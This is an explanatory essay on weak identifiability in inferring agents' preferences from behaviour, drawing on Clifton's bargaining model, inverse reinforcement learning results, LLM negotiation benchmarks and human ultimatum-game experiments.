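# Weak identifiability: why AI agents cannot read each other's preferences from behaviour

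## What an agent's behaviour can and cannot show

A statistical model is identifiable in a given setting if enough data from that setting would distinguish it from its rivals. If a rival predicts exactly the same data there, no amount of that data can separate the two, and the model is unidentifiable. Statisticians and economists have long used this idea, and it also applies when an agent, human or artificial, tries to infer what another agent wants from its behaviour.

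*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, a working paper by Jesse Clifton for the Center on Long-Term Risk dated 13 February 2021, applies the concept to AI systems that bargain with one another. Clifton argues that many combinations of preferences, beliefs and ways of deciding lead to the same behaviour, so an observer cannot recover them from behaviour without strong prior assumptions. A bargainer must still guess which offers the other side would accept and whether a refusal is final, and it may end up in a war if it mistakes a serious threat for a bluff.

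Clifton's example comes from the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a Responder either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. A Responder that keeps rejecting lopsided splits may dislike unfairness for its own sake, or it may be turning down low offers now to get better ones later, because it expects to meet the same people again. Depending on the details, the two explanations can predict exactly the same rejections.

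An observer who reasons in probabilities starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to rival explanations before seeing the data, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities it gives them afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. For explanations M₁ and M₂ and data D,

P(M₁ | D) / P(M₂ | D) = [P(D | M₁) / P(D | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)].

If both explanations predict the data equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, and the observer ends with the odds it started with, however many rounds it watches.

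The title of Clifton's paper refers to a milder problem, weak identifiability, in which rival models predict such similar data that the available data can barely separate them. In econometrics, the term usually means that a model is identified, but the data contain so little information that the standard large-sample approximations for estimates and tests fail (Andrews and Mikusheva 2014, *Weak Identification in Maximum Likelihood*). If one explanation predicts that a Responder rejects a certain offer 50 per cent of the time and another predicts 51 per cent, an observer would need thousands of rounds to choose between them, but could eventually do so. Clifton mentions this case briefly, as a wider problem with finite data, and analyses only the extreme case.

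### One policy, many preferences

An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Its planner is the decision procedure, including any biases and errors, that turns its preferences into that policy. An observer sees all or part of the policy and has to guess both the preferences and the planner.

An observer's guess about what an agent wants depends on its guess about how the agent plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefit, with payoffs of −1, −16 and 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing a payoff one step away by two and a payoff two steps away by three. At the start the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent pays the membership fee. Exercising is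 then worth −16 + 15 = −1, so an agent that did not foresee its change of mind goes home. An observer who knows about the discounting can see that the agent wanted to be fit but changed its mind. An observer who assumes consistent planning has to suppose that the agent liked paying the fee, since it could have gone home without paying.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour does not determine its preferences. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, and the agent in question is a person whom a machine is meant to serve. It represents preferences as a reward function R, which gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and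 returns a policy. The paper assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy π and the environment perfectly, which is more than any real observer knows. The observer must then split π into a planner and a reward function, and any pair with p(R) = π is a candidate.

The paper's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The policy by itself therefore excludes no reward function. Three pairs of planner and reward function illustrate the remaining candidates for a Responder that rejects low offers.

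- The indifferent planner returns π regardless of the reward, and comes with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The Responder wants nothing and rejects low offers by reflex.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It comes with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. The Responder values the act of rejecting a low offer, and nothing beyond it.
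- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and comes with the same reward function with its sign reversed. The Responder hates rejecting low offers and reliably does what it hates.

Nobody would believe the last of these, but it fits the behaviour perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage with regret, the gap between the best value an agent could achieve under a reward function and the value its policy does achieve. They use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If an observer knows nothing about the reward function R, any policy it follows has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. To see why, suppose the largest possible regret, M, occurs under R. A policy's regret under R is its distance from the best achievable value, and its regret under −R is its distance from the worst. These add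 up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. The bound applies to harm to the observed agent, which matters most for a machine that acts on a person's behalf. A bargainer's losses have a different source, described in the last part of this section.

The usual response to results like this is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise simplicity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and show that favouring it does not help here. A short program can compute π from any candidate pair by applying the planner to the reward function, and another can build each of the three degenerate pairs from π. The degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest candidate. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does the pair with both signs reversed, at almost the same complexity, so favouring simplicity does not even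 distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

The result holds relative to a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could contrive a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. The further claim that the true pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. It is supported by how detailed human biases are (for example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine) and by disagreement between and within cultures about what counts as rational. This support may not apply to an AI system with a plain, well-engineered planner, but the argument about degenerate and reversed pairs still does, because its proof does not depend on the agent being human.

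Some ambiguity about an agent's reward function is harmless. Adding a constant to the function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change how it ranks options, so an observer usually loses nothing by not knowing which version is right. Other ambiguity can be resolved by observing the agent in more environments. A traveller who always takes the same road may like it or may have no other, and closing the road will show which. If an agent always acts optimally, observing it across a rich enough class of environments removes this kind of doubt entirely. More observation may not resolve ambiguity about the agent's rationality. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function gives, by definition, the same policy as the original pair in every environment the observer could try.

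### Several agents at once

The difficulties so far concern one agent acting alone. Clifton gives two reasons why they are worse when agents interact. First, there is more to model. A Responder that rejects low offers to build a reputation is itself modelling future Proposers, so the observer needs a model of that model. An observer that allows for k levels of such reasoning has k models to weigh, and with three or more agents, each has to consider what the others believe about one another. Second, bargaining agents may want to hide their private information, meaning what one party knows about itself and the others do not. In an overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as a special reason to expect that models of other agents "may be badly underdetermined by data".

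If an agent cares about others, an observer must infer how much it cares as well as what it wants for itself. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each agent's reward as its own interest plus a weight, positive or negative, on the interests of the rest of its group. They find that an observer that sees the agents in only one group cannot in general recover each agent's own interests, even if it knows all the weights.

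The structure of games adds a further difficulty. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing its action alone, so an observed equilibrium carries information about what each player would lose by deviating, and little else. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) work this out for the stag hunt in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. They do best if both choose stag, and both do badly if only one switches to hare. Hunting hare together is a second, worse equilibrium.

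Suppose an observer sees both players hunt stag every time. It can conclude that stag pays player 1 at least as well as hare when player 2 hunts stag, and likewise for player 2 with the roles reversed. The observations do not constrain either player's payoffs when the other hunts hare. The table sets a standard stag hunt beside two rival payoff tables from Freihaut and Ramponi, both of which fit the observations. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

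| | Both stag | 1 stag, 2 hare | 1 hare, 2 stag | Both hare | Best reply to hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Hare |
| First rival | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | Stag |
| Second rival | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 | Stag |

In the first rival game, stag is the better choice whatever the other player does, so there is no longer a coordination problem. The second has new equilibria in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, which makes it closer to a game of chicken than to a stag hunt. Even with an endless record of successful joint hunts, an observer could not tell which of the three games was being played.

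Freihaut and Ramponi address this problem by assuming that the players choose with some noise. Each player favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one, and the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected payoff divided by a noise level. This is called entropy regularisation because the model gives players a bonus for keeping their choices random. With enough noise, the game has a single equilibrium, in which both players sometimes hunt hare. The record then contains every action, and the frequencies give information about how much better one action is than another.

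In their worked case player 1 hunts stag 78 per cent of the time and player 2 does so 89 per cent of the time. The observer knows both noise levels and knows that the payoffs are symmetric. Write A for the payoff when both hunt stag, B for hunting hare against stag, C for hunting stag against hare, and D when both hunt hare. The frequencies then give two equations:

0.89(A − B) − 0.11(D − C) = 2.58
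0.78(A − B) − 0.22(D − C) = 2.14

The solution is A − B ≈ 3 and D − C ≈ 1, which excludes both rival tables. The four payoffs remain unknown, but the two differences are enough to predict how a player would respond to any mixture of stag and hare. In simulations for the final version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi found that reward functions recovered from noisy play matched the true ones much more closely. In simple games, the recovered functions also created no new equilibria in which each player sticks to a single action.

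The remedy adds an assumption about the planner. The observer has to believe that the agent errs in this particular way and know by how much. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) examines the case where the observer does not know how much the agent errs. Choice probabilities in the model depend only on payoffs divided by noise, so doubling both changes nothing, and a careful agent playing for low stakes looks exactly like an erratic agent playing for high ones. Rescaling the payoffs was harmless for a perfectly rational agent, but it matters here because the careful agent, with little else at stake, will respond far more than the erratic one to the same side payment. Virk and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the payoffs in advance, which is another assumption. If that size is wrong, the method still recovers the relative importance of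 the payoffs' features, but not the stakes or the noise.

### Whether prediction is enough

A sceptic might reply that a bargainer only needs to predict what the other agent will do, not know its true preferences, so any model that fits the record should serve. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, taken alone, gives this objection some support. It assumes an observer who already knows the whole policy, and a pair and its reversal predict the same behaviour everywhere. A bargainer could therefore adopt either one, and the choice would never lead to a bad offer.

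But real records cover only part of a policy. Clifton calls a model unidentifiable when no amount of data *from the environment in question* would reveal the policy exactly, and explanations that agree in that environment can disagree outside it. In the stag hunt, all three payoff tables are consistent with a player who keeps hunting stag as long as the partner does, although in the second rival table hunting hare would give that player the same payoff. If the partner changes to hare, the true table predicts that the player will also switch, while both rivals predict that the player will keep hunting stag. A partner that planned around the wrong table would mispredict the player's response precisely when it tried something new, such as making an offer nobody had made before.

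Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a general version. In their setting a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, as poachers respond to a ranger's patrols. The follower's response depends on its payoffs averaged over the leader's mix of actions, so payoff differences that cancel out in the average do not affect its behaviour until the mix changes. The paper shows that in some games, a leader that has watched responses to only one policy, for however long, cannot guarantee with probability above one half that its next policy will come within a fixed distance of the best one. The theorem does not show that most games are like this, but it is ordinary for a party that has always behaved one way to consider behaving another.

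Behaviour can also leave an agent's beliefs uncertain, even when its preferences are known. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants the best average outcome for its patients. They construct two models of the world that the AI might hold, which agree on every observed frequency of blood pressure and outcome under both treatments. The AI then meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. For these patients, the first and second treatments succeed 20 and 80 per cent of the time under one model, but 80 and 40 per cent under the other. The AI would prescribe opposite treatments depending on which model it held, and we can't tell which from its past prescriptions.

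Behaviour still provides some evidence. Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where it learned. They then derive exact conditions under which an observer can rule out some of the agent's choices in a new setting. Observing the agent in several settings tightens the bounds on what it might choose. If the agent learns that something has changed but not what, the observer cannot rule out any choice.

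Clifton's argument is therefore only that an observer cannot recover an agent's preferences from behaviour without making assumptions about the agent. People infer one another's preferences every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions did not come from observation. An AI system that bargains with a stranger also needs such assumptions, and its prior contains them. When the stranger's observed behaviour fits two explanations equally well, the prior alone determines how much weight the system gives each one in its offer.

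## Choosing an offer when two explanations fit the record

A Proposer may watch a Responder for years without being able to tell whether the Responder dislikes unfairness or cares about its reputation, but it still has to make an offer. Clifton models this choice with a simple ultimatum game in which the pot is worth 1 and the Proposer offers the Responder a share s.

The Responder regards any share below 0.4 as unfair. F measures how much it dislikes accepting an unfair share, and I is what it expects to gain in future games by rejecting one. Its utilities are:

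accept: s − F if s < 0.4, and s otherwise
reject: I if s < 0.4, and 0 otherwise

The Responder therefore accepts an unfair share only if s − F is greater than I, that is, if s is greater than F + I. An observer can work out F + I from the offers the Responder rejects, but no record of these games will show how the sum divides into F and I.

Clifton compares two candidate models. In the fairness model, F is 0.15 and I is 0.05, so the Responder mostly dislikes the unfairness itself. In the reputation model, F is 0.05 and I is 0.15. The sum is 0.2 in both, so both predict that the Responder rejects every offer up to 0.2 and accepts everything above it. The Proposer's posterior therefore equals its prior, however many games they play.

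The Proposer now meets the Responder in a game that both know they will play only once. Rejecting an offer can no longer bring better ones later, so I drops out, leaving only F. The Responder will accept anything above 0.15 if the fairness model is true, and anything above 0.05 if the reputation model is true. The two models' predictions matched in every past game, but they differ for offers between 0.05 and 0.15.

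### When a low offer is worth the risk

Only two offers make sense in this last game. An offer just above 0.05 leaves the Proposer with about 0.95, provided the reputation model is true. An offer just above 0.15 leaves it with about 0.85 under either model. Let p be the probability that the Proposer gives to the reputation model. Its expected payoffs are then roughly:

low offer: 0.95p
safe offer: 0.85

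Clifton plots the payoffs for two priors. At p = 0.5, the low offer is worth 0.475, so the Proposer makes the safe offer. At p = 0.9, the low offer is worth 0.855, slightly more than the safe offer's 0.85, so the Proposer makes the low offer. Clifton supposes that the fairness model is true, so the Responder rejects the low offer and both get nothing.

Clifton considers only these two cases, but his formula also gives the break-even point, the failure rates and the value of better information. The low offer is the better choice only if p is above 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895, so his prior of 0.9 is only just high enough. He admits that he biased the example by giving so much weight to the wrong model, but argues that people usually count on data to correct a bad prior, which no amount of data can do here.

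The threshold for gambling on a low offer depends on the payoffs. Suppose the fairness model had F = 0.35, with the sum F + I still equal in the two models. A safe offer would then leave the Proposer only 0.65, and the Proposer would gamble at any p above 0.68. A loss from rejection raises the threshold. If the Proposer also lost 1 when its offer was rejected, as it might in a war, it would need to be about 95 per cent sure before making the low offer in Clifton's original game.

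Bargaining can fail here even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose that nine in ten Responders with this record care only about reputation, in the sense of Clifton's second model, and that the Proposer knows this. Its p of 0.9 is correct and the low offer is its best choice, yet one in ten Responders will reject the offer. On average, the Proposer gains 0.005 by making the low offer instead of the higher one. The two players together lose 0.1, because the pot is lost one time in ten, and the Responder's average share falls from 0.15 to 0.045.

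A Proposer with correct probabilities never gambles below the break-even point, so in this game it fails at most 10.5 per cent of the time. A wrong prior removes that limit. If the Proposer believes p is 0.9 but only half of such Responders fit the reputation model, half of its offers fail and it averages 0.475 instead of the 0.85 it would get by playing safe. The opposite mistake, playing safe against Responders who would all have accepted 0.05, loses only 0.10.

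If the Proposer learned which model was true before making its offer, it would average 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.94 at p = 0.9. That is 0.085 more than it gets by gambling, so it should pay at most 0.085 for a test that separates the models. At p = 0.5 the gain is 0.05. The Responder also benefits at p = 0.9, because the Proposer's knowledge prevents rejections and raises the Responder's average share from 0.045 to 0.06. At p = 0.5 the Responder is worse off on average, because the Proposer would otherwise have played safe and now offers some Responders less.

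### Better priors, averaging, or playing safe

Clifton proposes two remedies. The first is to give agents good priors about one another, or more generally good biases in how they reason about other agents. The second is to make sure an agent can reason over all the models that fit the data, of which there may be very many. An ideal Bayesian averages over all of them by definition, but Clifton notes that this may be computationally hard for a real system.

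In the ultimatum game, an agent that picks the most probable explanation and acts as if it were certain makes the low offer as soon as p passes 0.5. If the correct p is 0.6, that offer fails four times in ten and earns the agent 0.57 on average, when it could have had 0.85. Averaging over both explanations prevents this mistake for every p between 0.5 and 0.895. Above 0.895, an agent that averages also makes the low offer, and only a different prior would change that. That prior cannot come from the record, so a designer would have to base it on something else, such as knowledge of how similar agents were built or an agreement between the parties about what to assume.

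A third option is to always make the safe offer. This requires no view about p, and the loss in this game is small, at 0.005 when p = 0.9 and never more than 0.10. But the offer is safe only if the list of explanations is complete. A Responder with F = 0.18 and I = 0.02 would have produced the same record but would reject an offer of 0.16.

The Proposer can guard against this by offering slightly more than 0.2, the lowest level the Responder has always accepted. If I is not negative, F cannot be larger than F + I, so the offer succeeds however the sum is divided between F and I. The table compares the three offers.

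| Offer | Expected payoff at p = 0.5 | Expected payoff at p = 0.9 | Payoff if the fairness model is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.855 | 0 |
| Just above 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Just above 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Even the last offer assumes that I is not negative. It would be negative if the Responder had been accepting poor offers for fear that a refusal would drive future partners away. In a game played once, the Responder would not have that fear and might reject an offer it used to accept.

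Making the safe offer has two wider problems. If Proposers always offer enough to satisfy the most demanding plausible Responder, every Responder has a reason to look demanding. There may also be no safe offer. If one plausible Responder would insist on 0.7 and the Proposer cannot go above 0.5, the Proposer has to judge which Responder it is facing. When the Proposer can offer enough, though, the safe offer is a better default than Clifton's remedies, because it still works when the prior is wrong.

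### What language models do with what they infer

The Proposer in this example reasons perfectly. A real negotiator might also misread the evidence, or read it correctly and bargain badly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark designed to separate these failures. A language model haggles over a single price for up to ten rounds with a simulated buyer or seller. The model cannot see the other party's reservation price (the worst price it would accept), its urgency or its stance, which may be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 episodes.

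Because the simulated party follows a known formula, the researchers can calculate exactly what a perfect Bayesian would believe after each round. They compare three conditions:

- In the base condition, the model sees only the prices and messages and must infer the rest.
- In the oracle-posterior condition, it also receives a summary of the exact posterior in every round.
- In the revealed-type condition, it receives the true reservation price, urgency and stance.

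They also compute a reference policy that acts as well as possible on the exact posterior. The improvement from the first condition to the second measures what the model loses through poor inference, and the improvement from the second to the third measures what it loses to the uncertainty that remains after perfect inference. Any gap between the third condition and the reference policy measures poor control, meaning a failure to act well on known facts.

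For the stronger models, remaining uncertainty was the largest part of the gap. It accounted for 53 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, with 18 per cent due to inference and 29 per cent to control. The uncertainty share was 82 per cent for Grok 4.20 and 130 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. A share can exceed 100 per cent because a model given the truth can beat the reference policy, which has only the posterior. For GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, control made up 98 per cent of the gap.

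The leading models' reported beliefs did not improve over the ten rounds, and some got worse, so these figures do not show that the stronger models were good at inference. Correct beliefs improved their results only slightly, by 1 per cent of the gap for Opus 4.7. Zhang and colleagues note that a model may be unable to turn a posterior into a better price, and that in some episodes the hidden facts make little difference to the best decision.

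Another experiment with GPT-5 shows which hidden fact matters most. The score is the share of the surplus that the model captures, where the surplus is the gap between the two sides' reservation prices.

| What the model knows, without seeing the other side's messages | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and actions only | 56% | 20% |
| Also the formula behind the simulated party | 61% | 17% |
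| Also its type of behaviour, urgency and stance | 64% | 15% |
| Also its reservation price | 97% | 18% |

GPT-5 gained little until it learned the other side's reservation price. Like F in the last round of Clifton's game, this price shows directly which offers the other side will accept. GPT-4o-mini could not use even this information.

TERMS-Bench is easier than Clifton's problem in two ways. The simulated party follows a fixed policy, so it never tries to infer the model's beliefs or mislead it. The exact posterior also starts from the simulation's true prior, which nobody has when dealing with a stranger. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may control their bargaining better, but better reasoning would not let them recover a fact that the evidence leaves open.

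### Knowing the other side's priorities

More information does not always help the side that has it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate the purchase of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each side had its own random weights on them. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials. In the results, 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

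| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance, but there is no sign of the gain one would expect. A buyer who had the list did only 0.016 better, which could also be chance.

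The models had understood the lists. Cosentino and colleagues used another model to extract beliefs from the negotiators' written reasoning and found that, by the middle of the talks, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with an accuracy above 0.7. Sellers then tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, without asking for much in return. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

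The researchers also tried making each agent name a concession and a demand before every offer. This did not bring informed agents closer to an efficient contract, and the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent. The rise may mean little, since talks in the same uninformed set-up failed 13 per cent of the time in one experiment and 5 per cent in the other.

The agents had different information here than when GPT-5 jumped to 97 per cent, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A negotiator given a reservation price knows what to offer, but one given a ranked list of priorities still has to work out which trades to propose across ten terms, and in what order. The main experiments also used Qwen3-235B, and a replication used DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 models well behind the current frontier. Still, the result suggests that solving the inference problem would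 not be enough, because an agent could have an accurate model of its counterpart and fail to benefit from it.

### Bargaining over several rounds

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over the quantity and payment in supply contracts. The models almost always reached a deal. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Unlike the simulated party in TERMS-Bench, the buyer was a language model with a reason to hide what it knew. The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side acts as well as it can given its beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

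In the 2,160 main negotiations, the models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint profit. The benchmark achieved 100 per cent on both measures. The models were also slower, taking 2.98 rounds on average against the benchmark's 1.25. After accounting for the experiment's costs of delay, the models captured 66.2 per cent of the possible profit, against 96.4 per cent for the benchmark.

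Part of the delay came from how sellers handled their uncertainty. In the benchmark, a seller that moves first makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer counters, so the reply reveals the buyer's type. The models instead opened with an average of 60.5 units, close to the midpoint between the two levels of demand. Some high-demand buyers also tried to pass as low-demand ones. Liang and Xu classified an average of 13.8 per cent of high-demand buyers' turns in this way, compared with 1.3 per cent for low-demand buyers.

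They also varied the prior, giving sellers a 30, 50 or 70 per cent probability of high demand while keeping the two kinds of buyer equally common. As that probability rose, the buyers' share of the profit fell from 44 to 40 to 37 per cent, but agreement stayed at about 98 or 99 per cent. A wrong prior therefore changed how the profit was split but rarely prevented a deal. Alibaba's Qwen models showed no consistent response to the prior.

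In Clifton's game, by contrast, the Proposer has only one chance, so a wrong prior loses the whole pot. With more rounds, a low opening offer can be a good strategy. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models with hidden reservation prices. The most successful model opened aggressively and then conceded in steps. It had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement.

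The same approach would solve Clifton's problem only if a Responder of the reputation type accepted the first offer. The Proposer could then open just above 0.05, raise a rejected offer to just above 0.15, and average 0.94 at p = 0.9, as much as if it had known the Responder's type. But if a Responder of the reputation type expects a second offer, it gets 0.10 more by refusing the first and waiting. Both types then reject the opening offer, so the Proposer learns nothing from the refusal.

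## Finding evidence that separates the explanations

A model that nobody can identify in one setting may be easy to identify in another. Clifton's two Responders behave alike only while a rejection can bring better offers later. If each is offered 0.10 in a game that it knows it will play only once, with nobody watching, the one that mainly dislikes unfairness (F = 0.15) rejects and the one that mainly cares about its reputation (F = 0.05) accepts. One such round separates the two explanations, which no number of ordinary games could do. Any offer between 0.05 and 0.15 would work, but 0.10 leaves the most room for error on both sides.

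Such a round is hard to arrange because its result is useful only if a later Proposer learns of it, yet the Responder has to believe that no later Proposer will. Experimenters can arrange one more easily than bargainers can, because they don't have to make a deal with their subjects afterwards.

### Experiments that remove the reputational motive

In *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior*, Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (2002) had 192 people in Jerusalem and Bonn play a reduced ultimatum game over ten points. The Proposer could offer an equal split, which the Responder had to accept, or keep eight points and offer two, which the Responder could reject. Everyone played eight rounds, each with a new partner. In half of the sessions, the Proposers saw each response immediately. In the other half, they learned only their total earnings, after the last round, so they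 could not learn from a rejection in time to make another Responder a better offer.

Responders rejected 40.6 per cent of the unequal offers when Proposers could see the response and 22.5 per cent when they could not. The evidence for a difference is fairly weak (p = 0.090, one-tailed), since there were only six sessions of each kind and the rejection rate in the sessions where Proposers could see the response ranged from 10 to 80 per cent. But the gap shrank over time and had almost disappeared by the last two rounds. That fits a reputational motive, because a reputation is less useful when fewer rounds remain. If Responders had simply enjoyed punishing people openly, the gap should have lasted.

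In this game, the Proposer still loses eight points when the Responder rejects, even if the Proposer finds out late. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) removed that effect too. In their impunity game, the Proposer keeps its share whatever the Responder does, so a Responder who rejects loses money and makes the outcome more unequal. Between 30 and 40 per cent of Responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the standard ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version, in which the Proposer never learned of the rejection. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that anger or moral disgust can commit people to rejecting unfair offers regardless of the consequences.

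Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, objected that this version was not fully private. Participants had handed their envelopes to an experimenter, who later returned them, so they might have felt that someone knew what they had chosen. In their own experiment, Ma and colleagues had 427 students in Hefei each take an envelope containing an offer and some cash into a cubicle. The students took the money or left it in the envelope, then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. For some students, an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. The students were led to believe that the Proposers were real, but they were invented.

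*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) used real Proposers. The 156 participants in Utrecht played 48 rounds with changing partners, half ultimatum games and half impunity games. Only the Responders knew which game they were playing, so the Proposers could not adjust their offers to the game. The Proposers received no feedback until the end, when they learned their total points.

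The table shows how often Responders rejected an offer of one fifth of the money in the last two experiments and in Abbink and colleagues' experiment.

| Experiment | Does a rejection cost the Proposer? | Who can see the decision? | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbink and colleagues | Yes | Proposer, at once | 40.6% |
| Abbink and colleagues | Yes | Proposer sees only final earnings | 22.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | No | Proposer and a watching experimenter | 59.2% |
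| Ma and colleagues | No | A watching experimenter only | 58.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | No | Proposer only | 52.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | No | Nobody | 31.3% |
| Buskens and colleagues | Yes | Proposer sees only final earnings | 33.3% |
| Buskens and colleagues | No | Proposer never learns of it | 6.5% |

These results make it unlikely that people reject unfair offers only for the sake of their reputation, because many still reject them when doing so cannot influence later offers. An audience also matters, since almost twice as many of the students in Ma and colleagues' study rejected the offer when someone could see them. In Clifton's terms, people seem to have both an F and an I.

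The experiments give conflicting evidence about what F consists of. Ma and colleagues attribute the private rejections to negative emotions. Buskens and colleagues' participants reported more anger in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, but rejected far fewer offers in the impunity game. This suggests that they rejected offers in the ultimatum game to punish the Proposer or even out the result, neither of which they could do in the impunity game. It is unclear why the two teams' results differ so much. A student who makes one decision about an envelope of cash may behave differently from one who plays 48 rounds and can compare the two games.

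This matters for prediction because F is a sum of motives that an ordinary ultimatum game cannot separate. A Responder that rejects to punish will accept an unfair offer once punishment is impossible, but one that rejects out of anger may not. In *An embarrassment of riches*, Bicchieri and Zhang (2012) compare three utility functions that economists have proposed to explain fair behaviour in such games, each based on a different interpretation of the same kind of data. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe were still asking in 2025 what drives the rejections.

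Bicchieri and Zhang also point to a weakness in changing the setting. People keep more money and care less about the other side when experimenters describe a game as a market transaction than when they describe the same game as a fair division. A test in a new setting may therefore change the preferences it is supposed to measure. Clifton's model avoids this by assuming that F is the same in the private game as in the public ones. If preferences depend on context, a forecaster needs a rule for predicting which preferences each context produces, and Bicchieri points out in *A taste for fairness* that nobody has provided one. The safest test is one that resembles the deal the Proposer wants to make.

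Even a perfect version of these experiments would only give a Proposer a better prior. If 30 per cent of people reject unfair offers in private, a Proposer knows roughly what to expect from a stranger from the same population, but it has to test the stranger to find out which kind of person they are.

### Why a Responder might fake the result

The students in Hefei who decided with nobody watching had no reason to fake their preferences, because nobody could connect them with their decisions. A Responder that expects to bargain again may have a reason to fake its preferences. Clifton does not work out such a case, but his model can be extended to show when faking would benefit the Responder.

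Suppose the Responder with F = 0.05 receives the test offer of 0.10 and knows that another Proposer will hear the result before making the Responder one last offer. Accepting is worth 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 now, but it reveals that F is low. The next Proposer then offers just above 0.05, which is worth almost nothing to the Responder. Rejecting the test offer gives up 0.05, but if the next Proposer takes the rejection as proof that F is high, it offers 0.15, which is worth 0.10 to the Responder and leaves it about 0.05 better off overall than if it had accepted.

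The Responder should still reject if it thinks the next Proposer is more than 50% likely to hear of the test. With ten later deals at stake, a chance above 5% is enough.

The Responder with F = 0.15 also rejects the test offer, since accepting would be worth −0.05 to it. This is called pooling, where agents with different private information behave alike, so their behaviour does not reveal which is which. If the Proposer expects pooling, both models predict the rejection with certainty, so by Bayes' rule the Proposer's odds do not change.

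The result depends on those odds. At p = 0.5, a Proposer that learns nothing makes the safe offer of 0.15, which is what the low-F Responder wanted, so the pooling continues. At p = 0.9, a Proposer that learns nothing makes the low offer anyway, so the low-F Responder has given up 0.05 for no benefit. But if low-F Responders stopped faking, a rejection would become convincing again, and faking would be worthwhile. In equilibrium at p = 0.9, they fake about 94 per cent of the time, and the Proposer responds to a rejection with the safe offer half of the time. The Proposer's expected payoff in the final game is then 0.855, the same as without the test.

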